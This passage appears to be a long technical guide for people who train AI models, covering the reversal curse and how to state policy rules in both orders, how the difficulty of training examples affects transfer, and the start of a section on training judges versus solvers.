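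This problem does not occur when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size reversed between 97% and 100% of the same celebrity facts when the prompt stated them. The models can reverse a fact they are given, but they cannot retrieve one from their weights in an order they were not trained on. A company can therefore avoid the problem by putting its policy in the assistant's prompt instead of training the assistant on it.

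### Neither order is the better one

The test in the instruction experiment always gave the question and asked for the answer, so it could only favour the question-first wording. The result therefore does not show one-way transfer, or that question-first data are better. The celebrity experiment tested both directions, and transfer failed in both, so the training data need to include both orders.

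Next-word prediction does not inherently favour one order. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues on purely theoretical grounds that a body of text and its mirror image give the same training loss once the vocabulary and positions are relabelled to match. A model trained on backwards text should then have the same difficulty in the opposite direction.

Another possible explanation is that models do not understand inverse relations, such as "father of" and "son of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from word order by training small models from scratch on invented families. It found that accuracy depended on the order of the names, not on the relation word. If the text says only "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" needs the inverse relation but keeps the order of the names,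 with A given and B wanted. With suitable training, models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse on questions that gave B and asked for A, even when the questions used the original word "father".

Zhu and colleagues also tested the remedy by training models on text that stated people's jobs in both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". The models then answered questions in either direction with nearly the same accuracy. Most of the results come from single training runs on template sentences, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the researchers chose everything the models read.

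Uneven training data can make a deployed model's failure in both directions look like a failure in only one. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time, probably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" much more often than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". The gap is smaller in newer models but has not closed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. GPT-4 answered different questions, so the numbers do not measure progress between the two models. Training data that state more facts both ways could also make the gap smaller.

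### An exception in multiple-choice questions

In one kind of test, one order really is better. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model are typical:

| Order in the training text | Open: name given | Open: description given | Multiple choice: name given | Multiple choice: description given |
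| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

Open-question scores are the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, and multiple-choice scores are the percentage of correct choices. On open questions, training in one order helps only with questions that follow the same order. On multiple-choice questions, name-first training works in both directions, while description-first training leaves the model close to the 25% it would get by guessing, even on questions it can answer correctly without seeing options.

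Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Between 70% and 100% of the recalled facts began with a name, depending on the model and the test. Starting with a name works well after name-first training, because the model can then recall the matching description, but after description-first training it cannot. One model, for example, had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony was called Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose him.

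One-way recall also affects how much a multiple-choice test reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models and found reverse questions no harder than direct ones when the models were given answer options. The paper concludes that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But a model given four names can recall the description that goes with each and pick the name that matches, without having stored anything in reverse. If a model will have to answer without options, an overseer should test it with open questions.

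Despite this exception, the remedy is still to state each fact in both orders, because that includes the name-first version. The exception does make a document that uses only the description-first order a poor choice for facts about people. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with books and their stories, but did not test rules of conduct.

### Writing the missing order into the data

The most direct way to supply the missing order is to write it, and a language model can do most of the writing, since it reverses facts easily when they are in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the celebrity facts. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost perfect on reversals. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, its accuracy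 was near zero. When the fine-tuning set also included model-written rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the data, accuracy was about as high as with everything in the prompt.

The near-zero result is below chance. The test compared the correct name with three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored 25%, which is about what the model scored before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the score because the data gave some other celebrities' names after their descriptions, and the model learned to put one of those names after any description. Data that state some facts in both orders and others in only one can therefore produce confident wrong answers about the facts stated in only one order.

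Lampinen and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning can achieve some reversal. They built an artificial world of 110 categories with nonsense names, such as "gruds" for dogs, and described it in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning on the articles gave above-chance accuracy on reversed facts, probably because related facts provided other ways to reach the answer. For example, training on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could help a model connect eagles with birds even when the question starts from eagles. Adding model-written inferences still raised accuracy substantially. A policy whose rules refer to one another may benefit in the same way as the articles, but an isolated rule would not.

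Instead of rewriting sentences, developers can reverse the text mechanically. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every document twice, once as written and once backwards. The model learns the backwards text as if it were a second language. Reversing word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns a name it will never need to write. On an artificial task, this method gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping each name intact gave 100% for both.

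Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on facts about invented celebrities. When the facts stated the name first and the test asked for the name given the description, accuracy after standard training was 0.0%. Reversing the training text while keeping names intact raised it to 89.7%, and cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens, then reversing the order of the chunks, raised it to 99.0%. When the facts stated the description first, the reverse test was harder because the model had to produce a whole description. Keeping only names intact raised accuracy from 4.0% to 6.0%, but reversing random chunks, which can hold a whole description, raised it to 70.0%. Accuracy in the trained order hardly changed.

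For the same amount of computation, the method also produces slightly lower general ability than training on fresh text, but it helps when text is scarce. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine standard benchmarks. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text scored 49.4. A second, trained on half of that text in both directions using random chunks, took as much computation and scored 48.8. A third, trained on the same half only forwards, scored 47.5.

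Training on reversed text does not let a model retrieve a fact from every clue. In another experiment, models were trained on short biographies that began with a person's name and then gave six facts, such as the date of birth. After training on reversed biographies that kept names intact, a model produced the right full name 99.0% of the time when given all six facts, but 0.0% of the time when given only the date of birth. The name came after all six facts in the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to predict it from the six together. If users will supply only one clue, the training data need a sentence that gives that clue alone, followed by the answer.

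### Changing what the model has to predict

Masked training leaves the documents as they are and changes the prediction task. The trainer blanks out some words in a sentence, and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. If the blank falls on the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time", the model has to predict the name from the title. One sentence can therefore give practice in both directions.

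Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which some facts appeared in only one direction. Models built for masked training reached 100% on reversals of artificial facts, 60.2% on comparisons between nonsense words and 86.4% on the invented celebrities. They also tried a version for ordinary left-to-right models. Each training example contained a copy of the sentence with words blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and the model was trained to predict only the full sentence. B had therefore already appeared in the first copy when the model predicted A. This version reached 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0% on the same three datasets. On the last two, the methods used different pretrained models, so the difference may not be due to the methods alone.

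To find out which blanks mattered, Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training but never blanked out A, the name that the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, so the model has to practise predicting A from B, not just see words on both sides of a blank.

They then tested whether masked training had produced a single record of each fact that the model could use in both directions. They compared the model's internal activity when it answered a question and when it answered the reverse question, and found that the two were very different. In left-to-right models trained with blanks, a simple linear classifier could not use differences in internal activity to distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. Masked training seems to store both directions, but separately, though a linear test could have missed a more complicated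 link between them.

Masked training leaves a puzzle, which Jeon and colleagues address. A blank at the start of "A is B" teaches the model to fill in "___ is B". The reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the blank on the other side of B. Why should practice on one help with the other? They study masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly chosen blanks and generate text by filling in blanks step by step. In a one-layer model of this kind, the support that a word B at position j gives to the answer A at a blank at position i is

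α(i,j) · Y(A,B)

Y(A,B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, regardless of word position. α(i,j) is the attention from the blank to B, which varies with position. Training on "___ is B" increases Y(A,B), which "B is ___" also uses, so the training carries over as long as the blank still attends to B when B comes before it. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores for the two positions are positively correlated.

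Their theory fits well with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. Predicting B from A relies on Y(B,A), and predicting A from B relies on a different number, Y(A,B). Next-word prediction on "A is B" increases only Y(B,A), while masked training can increase both.

The theory also implies that reversal should depend on how a model represents position. Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only that part of a one-layer model. With ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when a word's position altered the stored information itself. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding, a common method that affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which also affects only attention and keeps the two attention scores perfectly correlated. Accuracy in the trained order was above 98% in all three cases. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 0% in reverse.

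Large models follow the same pattern less neatly. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on facts about parents and children stated in one order. It correctly answered 48.3% of reversed questions when the parent came first in training and 43.7% when the child did. Qwen-3.5, a left-to-right reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, answered 3.0% and 1.0%, although it did better than LLaDA in the trained order (99.0% and 100.0%, compared with 76.7% and 87.7%). The test limited answers to 32 tokens, so Qwen-3.5 could not reason at length. With a higher limit, a model might list likely parents and check each one in the forward direction.

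### The identity bridge

All of these remedies give the model practice in predicting A from B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a partial way round this requirement. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of statement:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (repeated six times)
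- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two are the "identity bridge", and they add no information about who is married to whom. No training sentence leads from Bob to Alice. When asked for Bob's wife, the model was still right about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the plain facts alone. A second task, with parents and children, gave a similar result.

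The added sentences work by linking two descriptions of the same person. The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so it can apply the second fact to Bob. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens in a one-layer model, where training tends towards the simplest weights that fit all the statements, and those weights include the link from Bob to Alice.

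The method is fragile. When Ma and colleagues replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversals. Accuracy was near 100% when names were one token long, but about 10% when they were three. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it gave Bob as Bob's wife. Left-to-right training with the identity bridge can produce some real transfer between orders, but an overseer who already knows that Bob's wife is Alice would do better to write that sentence.

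### A rule for policies and factual documents

When a model is to learn a written policy through training, the overseer should state each rule from the situation to the action, and also from the action to the situation. A bank might write:

- When a customer asks to transfer more than £10,000, the assistant asks a member of staff for approval.
- The assistant asks a member of staff for approval when a customer asks to transfer more than £10,000.

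The situation-first sentence trains the assistant in the order it will work, since it receives a request and then has to act. The action-first sentence helps it answer "When do you need staff approval?" and helps a model reviewing the assistant's records work out which rule an action came from. If the bank cares equally about both kinds of use and states all its rules in one order, the training may cover no more than half of what the bank needs.

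Policies often put the action first, as in "Refuse requests for…" or "Escalate to a manager if…". This order gave less than 7% accuracy in the instruction experiment, so situation-first versions are the most urgent to add. Paraphrasing in the same order is not a substitute. Berglund and colleagues gave every fact 30 such paraphrases and still found no reversal. They could have put some of those paraphrases in the other order without adding more text.

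The situation-first and action-first versions must express the same rule. "If a transfer exceeds £10,000, ask for approval" does not imply that every request for approval concerns a large transfer, because other rules may require approval too. The writer or model drafting the reversal should change the word order but not the condition. If several situations call for the same action, each needs its own action-first sentence, and a summary can list them all. Each also needs its own situation-first sentence, because a model that has always seen the situations together may not respond to one alone.

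Factual documents should also state facts in both orders. A product manual should go from fault to cause and from cause to fault, and the same probably applies to documents about a model's intended character. Well-known facts are likely to appear in both orders somewhere in pretraining data, but a company's own rules and products appear only in the orders someone has written. The experiments used short invented facts and simple instructions, so applying their results to long policies is an inference. An overseer can check it with little effort by asking the trained model open questions in both directions, without the policy in the prompt.

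## Choosing how hard the training examples should be

Choosing the difficulty of the training examples involves a harder trade-off than stating facts in both orders, which is easy because a language model can write the missing version. Hard examples resemble the work that matters most, but they take more time and expertise to label, and more of the labels are wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If those experts labelled the GPQA questions as training data, at least 28% of their labels would be wrong.

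If training on easy examples improved performance on hard tasks, the overseer could label only easy examples, for which labels are cheap and reliable. If transfer ran only from hard to easy, a few expensive labels on hard examples might be more useful than many cheap labels on easy ones. If transfer failed in both directions, the training data would need examples at every level of difficulty the overseer cares about.

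### What a wrong label costs

Wrong labels reduce the value of training data by more than their number suggests. Take a task with yes-or-no labels, and suppose that a random fraction e of them are wrong. An example whose true answer is yes then has the label "yes" with probability 1 − e, and an example whose true answer is no has it with probability e. The learner has to detect the difference between the two groups, which has shrunk from 1 to 1 − 2e, while chance variation stays about the same. For the same precision it needs roughly

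1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many examples. That is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

Suppose a budget buys either 200 easy labels, of which 10% are wrong, or 100 hard labels, of which 20% are wrong. By this rule, the easy set is worth 128 correct labels and the hard set is worth 36. The hard set is better only if the model learns about three and a half times as much from one hard example as from one easy example. Experts' mistakes also tend not to be random. If the experts share a misconception, buying more labels from them only reinforces that misconception in the model.

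### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues measure easy-to-hard generalization with the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

All three scores come from the same hard test. Suppose an untrained model scores 50%, a model trained on easy examples scores 68%, and a model trained on hard examples scores 70%. Easy training gained 18 points and hard training gained 20, so easy training recovered 90% of the gap. A value above 100% means easy data worked better than hard data, and a negative value usually means easy data did harm.

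The ratio is unstable when training on hard data improves the score only slightly. If the baseline were 50%, the hard-trained model scored 52% and the easy-trained model scored 51%, the recovery would be 50%, but one more correct answer in a hundred from the easy-trained model would raise it to 100%. The ratio also compares easy data with correctly labelled hard data, which a real overseer may be unable to get. Training on easy data with a recovery of 80% could therefore work better than training on hard examples the overseer had labelled.

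### An early hopeful result

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, though they didn't use all seven for every set. Six reflected difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. Word problems that took two or three steps counted as easy, and those that took six to eleven counted as hard. The seventh measure was how badly smaller models predicted the answer.

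The main experiments used Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, with eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and no changes to its weights. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on hard questions. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 160 examples recovered a similar share on three of the four datasets, but less on word problems. On college questions, recovery was near 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

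Some of these figures are very imprecise. When school grade was the measure of difficulty, recovery on school science was 96%, with a margin of 10 points either way. Recovery was 97% on college questions with a margin of 59 points, 79% on word problems with a margin of 60, and 72% on trivia with a margin of 93, so the trivia result is compatible with no recovery at all.

Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples probably drew out knowledge it already had. They also did more than show the model how to format its answers, because when Hase and colleagues tried trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy on the hard test still depended on the difficulty of the examples in the prompt.

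They then tested the argument about cost. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity with 10 to 320 examples, and assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same spending, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In another experiment, they mislabelled a share of the easy examples and twice that share of the hard ones. On college questions, easy data became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

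Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. On college test questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade science recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues could test only questions that people had already labelled reliably, and they could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen some of them in pretraining.

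None of this shows that transfer is one-way, because hard data might help just as much on easy questions. To continue the invented case, suppose that on an easy test the untrained model scores 80%, the easy-trained model 90% and the hard-trained model 89%. Hard data recover 90% of the gap on easy tasks, so transfer is equally good in both directions. If the hard-trained model scored 81% instead, hard data would recover only 10%, and easy data would clearly be the better source. Hase and colleagues ran one check of this kind and found that hard examples gave higher accuracy on the easy test than easy examples did for some sets of questions, and lower accuracy for others.

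### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured transfer between ten levels in both directions. They took the levels from models' own results, using the answers that more than 4,000 models had given to each of six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. To turn the answers into a ranking, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every model j an ability θⱼ and every question i a difficulty βᵢ, and assumes that

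probability that model j answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

The probability of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of right and wrong answers. Refitting with a random quarter of the models barely changed the resulting ranking.

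Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's examples by difficulty, divided them into ten equal bins and made a transfer map with the bins as sources and targets. They used supervised fine-tuning on seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

Transfer weakened as the difficulty bins grew further apart. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins, but its accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training the same model on the hardest bins made it worse on easy questions than the untrained model. Across wide gaps, accuracy could fall below the untrained model's in either direction, so the failure is mostly two-way, like the reversal curse.

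Kordi and colleagues ran small experiments, with one training seed throughout. Each difficulty level held a tenth of a benchmark, which is about 130 examples for the arithmetic word problems and about 76 for one set of stories. With 130 questions, the standard error is about 4 points when accuracy is near 50%, so the result for any single pair of training and test levels is weak evidence. Transfer declined as the gap in difficulty grew, and this is better evidence because it appeared across models of several sizes from two developers. There were exceptions, such as the word problems, where Qwen models transferred moderately well between levels and Llama models mostly did not.

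### Does hard training win everywhere?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, reached a different conclusion with reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort competition mathematics problems into five levels, from the direct use of one rule to reasoning from axioms. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on a single level, rewarding correct final answers, and tested every model on an equal number of problems from all five levels.

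Training on the two hardest levels gave the best average scores. The smaller model scored 78.5% after training on level 4 or level 5, 72% after training on level 1, and 69% without training. The larger model scored 81% and 81.5% after training on the two hardest levels, and 79% both after training on level 1 and without training. Taken together, levels 4 and 5 gave higher scores than levels 1 to 3 at every test level for the larger model, and at every test level except the easiest for the smaller model.

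Chen and colleagues call this asymmetric generalization, meaning that training on hard problems helps on easy ones but not the reverse. They support the claim with raw scores on the problems in the training sets, but the large difference between those scores comes from the difficulty of the two tests. The larger model scored 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5, and 52% on level 5 after training on level 1. Before this training, it had already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52% on level 5. Training on level 5 therefore lowered the level 1 score by a point, and training on level 1 left the level 5 score unchanged.

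Subtracting the untrained scores in all four of their comparisons gives no consistent direction:

| Model and test | Effect of level 1 on level 5 (pp) | Effect of level 5 on level 1 (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters, training-set problems | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, training-set problems | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, balanced test | +10.0 | +2.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, balanced test | 0.0 | 0.0 |

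The largest effect in the table is the transfer from easy to hard problems, but it is very uncertain because the balanced test appears to have only about 40 problems per level, as implied by scores that move in steps of 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues also picked the version of each trained model that did best on the same test, which exaggerates the gains over the untrained model. Level 1 scores have little room to improve, so a small effect there isn't good evidence that hard training transfers poorly.

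The smaller model's scores, however, are consistent with Kordi and colleagues' finding about the distance between training and test difficulty. On level 5 of the balanced test, training on level 5 raised its accuracy from 22.5% to 47.5%. Training on level 4 produced the same gain, while level 3 produced 90% of it, level 2 produced 50% and level 1 produced 40%. The gain is only ten problems, so the exact percentages matter less than the order.

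The result is still useful to an overseer who can get correct answers to hard problems, since levels 4 and 5 were the best single levels to train on. They may have done well because they were not very hard for these models. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score better than the others. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. With the five attempts per problem that Chen and colleagues used, and a probability p of solving it each time, this happens with probability

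p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵

When the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, only 6% of problems give no training signal, compared with about 77% when the chance is 95% or 5%. Before training, the larger model already solved about 95% of level 1 problems and about half of level 5 problems, so it probably had far more to learn from level 5. Problems it almost never solved would have been as uninformative as level 1.

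### The best difficulty depends on the amount of data

The hardest data are rarely the best in supervised training either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on worked solutions. They measured difficulty by solution length and divided the problems into seven bands, from under 1,000 tokens to 16,000–20,000 tokens. They drew training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each band and scored the models on three mathematics tests.

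For a fixed number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty, peaked, then fell. With more examples, the peak moved towards harder data. Adding more easy examples also stopped helping sooner than adding harder ones. The stronger model could benefit from a wider range of difficulty than the weaker one.

Solution length is a crude measure of difficulty, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two others: how improbable the solution was under the base model, and how often a strong model failed the problem in 32 attempts. The pattern was the same with both. The best problems for small training sets were ones the strong model failed less than a quarter of the time, while the best for large sets were ones it failed between a quarter and half of the time.

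Liu and colleagues used a program to generate word problems so that they could set the exact number of arithmetic operations in each. After training on easy problems, a model improved on easy tests and got worse on hard ones. After training on a small number of very hard problems, it got worse at every level of difficulty. In both cases the model had fitted its training examples, so stopping too early did not cause the second failure. The model had fitted the few hard examples without learning a method that worked on new problems, and had lost some of its earlier skill.

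Liu and colleagues call the two problems the extrapolation gap and the generalization gap. The extrapolation gap is the loss from training on one kind of problem and testing on another. The generalization gap is the loss from learning a kind of problem from too few examples. They relate them with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected test loss ≤ training loss + C · √[(K + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C · TV

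Here n is the number of examples and C is the largest loss possible. K, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its pretrained state. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of cases under the two distributions. The square-root term limits the generalization gap and shrinks as n grows. The last term limits the extrapolation gap and doesn't depend on n.

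A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the best difficulty moves. Let h be the difficulty of the training data, from 0 to 1, and suppose the test is at level 1. Let the extrapolation gap be 40(1 − h) points and the generalization gap 2,000h²/√n points. The total is smallest at

h = √n / 100

With 1,600 examples, the best difficulty is 0.4, where the extrapolation gap is 24 points and the generalization gap is 8. Training at 0.8 would cut the extrapolation gap to 8 points but raise the generalization gap to 32. With 6,400 examples, the generalization gap at 0.8 falls to 16 points, and 0.8 becomes the best difficulty.

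The real bound explains the pattern but can't predict how well a model will do. The bound doesn't imply that harder data make K larger. Liu and colleagues add that as a reasonable interpretation, since a model should have to change more to fit problems further from what it can already do. When training and test data have no cases in common, TV is 1 and the bound allows the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing for a jump between separate levels of difficulty. TV is also the same in both directions, so any difference in the bound between easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy transfer has to come from how well the model learns its training data.

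### Changing the form of a problem

Training can transfer less well between two tasks that require the same method than between an easy and a hard version of one task. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested this with planning problems. For example, someone has to fetch a lawnmower (5 minutes), check the fuel (5) and the parts (15), start the mower (5) and cut the grass (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest total is 85 minutes. The researchers wrote the same kind of problem in ordinary language, as a graph of steps, and as code, then trained models on one form and tested them on all three.

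Training on graphs or code gave models high accuracy on problems in the same form, but it did not reliably improve their performance on problems in ordinary language and sometimes made it worse. Given a problem in words, a model trained only on graphs tended to add up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. When the researchers trained models on simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones in the same form, every training method helped except supervised training on answers without reasoning.

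Training on graph problems and then on ordinary-language problems worked better than training on ordinary language alone. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 69.8% in ordinary language after 80 steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary-language problems. It scored 78.2% after 40 steps on graphs followed by 40 on ordinary language, but only 43.1% when the order was reversed. Graph problems were useful preparation, but the model still needed training in the form users write in. An overseer who labels simple programming problems because a computer can check them should not assume that the skill will carry over to requests in plain English.

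### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in training method. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reasoning problems and tested them on longer ones. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems of one to five steps, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy on problems of eleven or more steps from 44% to 87%. Supervised training on worked solutions helped less, and sometimes made a model worse on two of the three kinds of problem. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), reinforcement learning on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns also enabled a model to solve some cubes scrambled with four or five. Neither study trained models only on hard problems and then tested them on easy ones.

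Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model practises on answers in its own words. Supervised training makes it imitate someone else's. Kordi and colleagues met this problem with competition mathematics, where training on the supplied solutions made every model significantly worse. They had to replace them with correct solutions that models had written. Some of the losses across wide gaps in their other experiments may therefore come from supervised training itself. Prompting with a few examples, the main method in Hase and colleagues' work, can't overwrite anything, which could explain why it gave such favourable results. (Verifiers trained on easy tasks may also generalise differently from models that write answers.)

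The studies also define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues compared their rankings of difficulty for models with human measures of difficulty and found that the two barely agree. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on arithmetic word problems, but at −0.08 on competition mathematics. Longer answers went with harder questions on competition mathematics (0.56) but with easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The hardest bin includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest bin includes a college-level question about classifying an enzyme.

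If school grade is only weakly related to how hard a question is for a model, then easy and hard sets chosen by grade overlap heavily in difficulty for the model. Good transfer between them may be transfer across a small difference in difficulty. The ten bins separate questions by difficulty for models much more cleanly, so the largest differences between training and test difficulty in Kordi and colleagues' experiments were probably larger than most of those in Hase and colleagues'.

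The amount of data also matters. The bins had between about 76 and 1,200 examples, and each model was trained on them for five passes, with all its weights updated. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that very hard data would do harm at that scale. Their largest sets were more than a hundred times the size of the largest bin. A study with a few hundred examples and one with a hundred thousand can therefore both be right even if they reach different conclusions about hard data.

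The gap in difficulty between training and test problems affects the result in every study that varied it. Even in the favourable results from Mordig and colleagues, accuracy was 98% on problems one step longer than any in training and declined gradually as problems got longer. None of the studies shows consistent one-way transfer between easy and hard tasks. Their results fit better with transfer that works across small gaps in difficulty, in either direction, and favours data the model can still learn from.

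### A rule for choosing difficulty

An overseer should train on the hardest examples whose labels they can trust, include a range of easier ones, and not rely on the model generalizing across a wide gap in difficulty. Whether a label can be trusted depends on how hard the example is for people, while what the model can learn from it depends on how hard it is for the model. These two kinds of difficulty are only weakly related, so a collection of tasks probably contains many examples that people find easy and the model finds hard, like the question about the rolling ball. Such examples are cheap to label correctly, and the model can still learn from them. None of these studies trained on them separately, but they seem the best use of a small budget.

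The overseer can measure difficulty by having the model attempt each labelled example several times and recording how often it succeeds. Examples that it always solves add little. Examples that it never solves need their labels checked, because the model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. Suppose 3% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model fails 20% of the examples with correct labels. It will appear to fail those 194 examples and nearly all of the 30 with wrong labels, so about 13% of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest bin of arithmetic word problems and found only five wrong labels, less than 4% of the bin, but that benchmark is well studied, and a company's own data could have a much higher share of wrong labels.

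To find out where labels stop being trustworthy, the overseer can have two qualified people independently label the same sample at each level of difficulty. If they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, and more labels from that level may not be worth collecting. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since two people can make the same mistake. Among problems easy enough to label reliably, the choice should depend on the amount of data. With around a thousand examples for supervised training, problems that a capable model usually solves are the better choice. With tens of thousands, the overseer can include many more problems that the model often fails.

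Easier examples should stay in the mixture even when hard labels are plentiful. Training on a single level of difficulty can hurt performance at the other end of the range, and users will keep asking easy questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) supports this with a different training method, in which a stronger model gives feedback on a student model's own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture. The order of examples seems to matter less. Mordig and colleagues compared several schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and none was consistently better than shuffling.

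To judge how well training will carry over to harder cases, the overseer can leave out the hardest level with trusted labels, train on the levels below it, and compare the trained and untrained models at every level. A bank might train on simple and moderately complex complaints, then test on the most complex ones its specialists can settle with confidence. If the gain shrinks from one level to the next, it will probably be smaller still on complaints the specialists can't settle. If the gain disappears at the hardest level they can check, the bank needs labels closer to that level, and adding more simple complaints is unlikely to help. Even a steady gain is only limited evidence about harder cases, since a wrong rule can fit all the easier examples as well as the right one.

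## Choosing whether to train a judge or a solver

A set of checked answers can be used to train a model in two ways. Suppose a bank's specialists have settled 1,000 complaints, and the overseer trusts their decisions. Solver training gives the model a complaint and rewards it for proposing the same decision as the specialists. Judge (or verifier) training gives the model a complaint and a proposed decision, and rewards it for correctly saying whether the decision is right. If the model proposes eight decisions per complaint, comparing each with the specialists' decision produces 8,000 examples for judge training with no extra work from the specialists.

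An overseer can also use a judge on unsettled complaints, to pick the best of several proposed decisions or to reward a solver. This works only if the judge's skill transfers to those complaints. A separate question is whether learning to judge makes a model better at solving, or vice versa.

### Judging problems harder than the training set

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on the first question. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and assumed that people could supply solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained a solver on worked solutions from those levels, and a judge on the same levels to predict whether each step of a solution was correct. They then used the judge on problems from all five levels.

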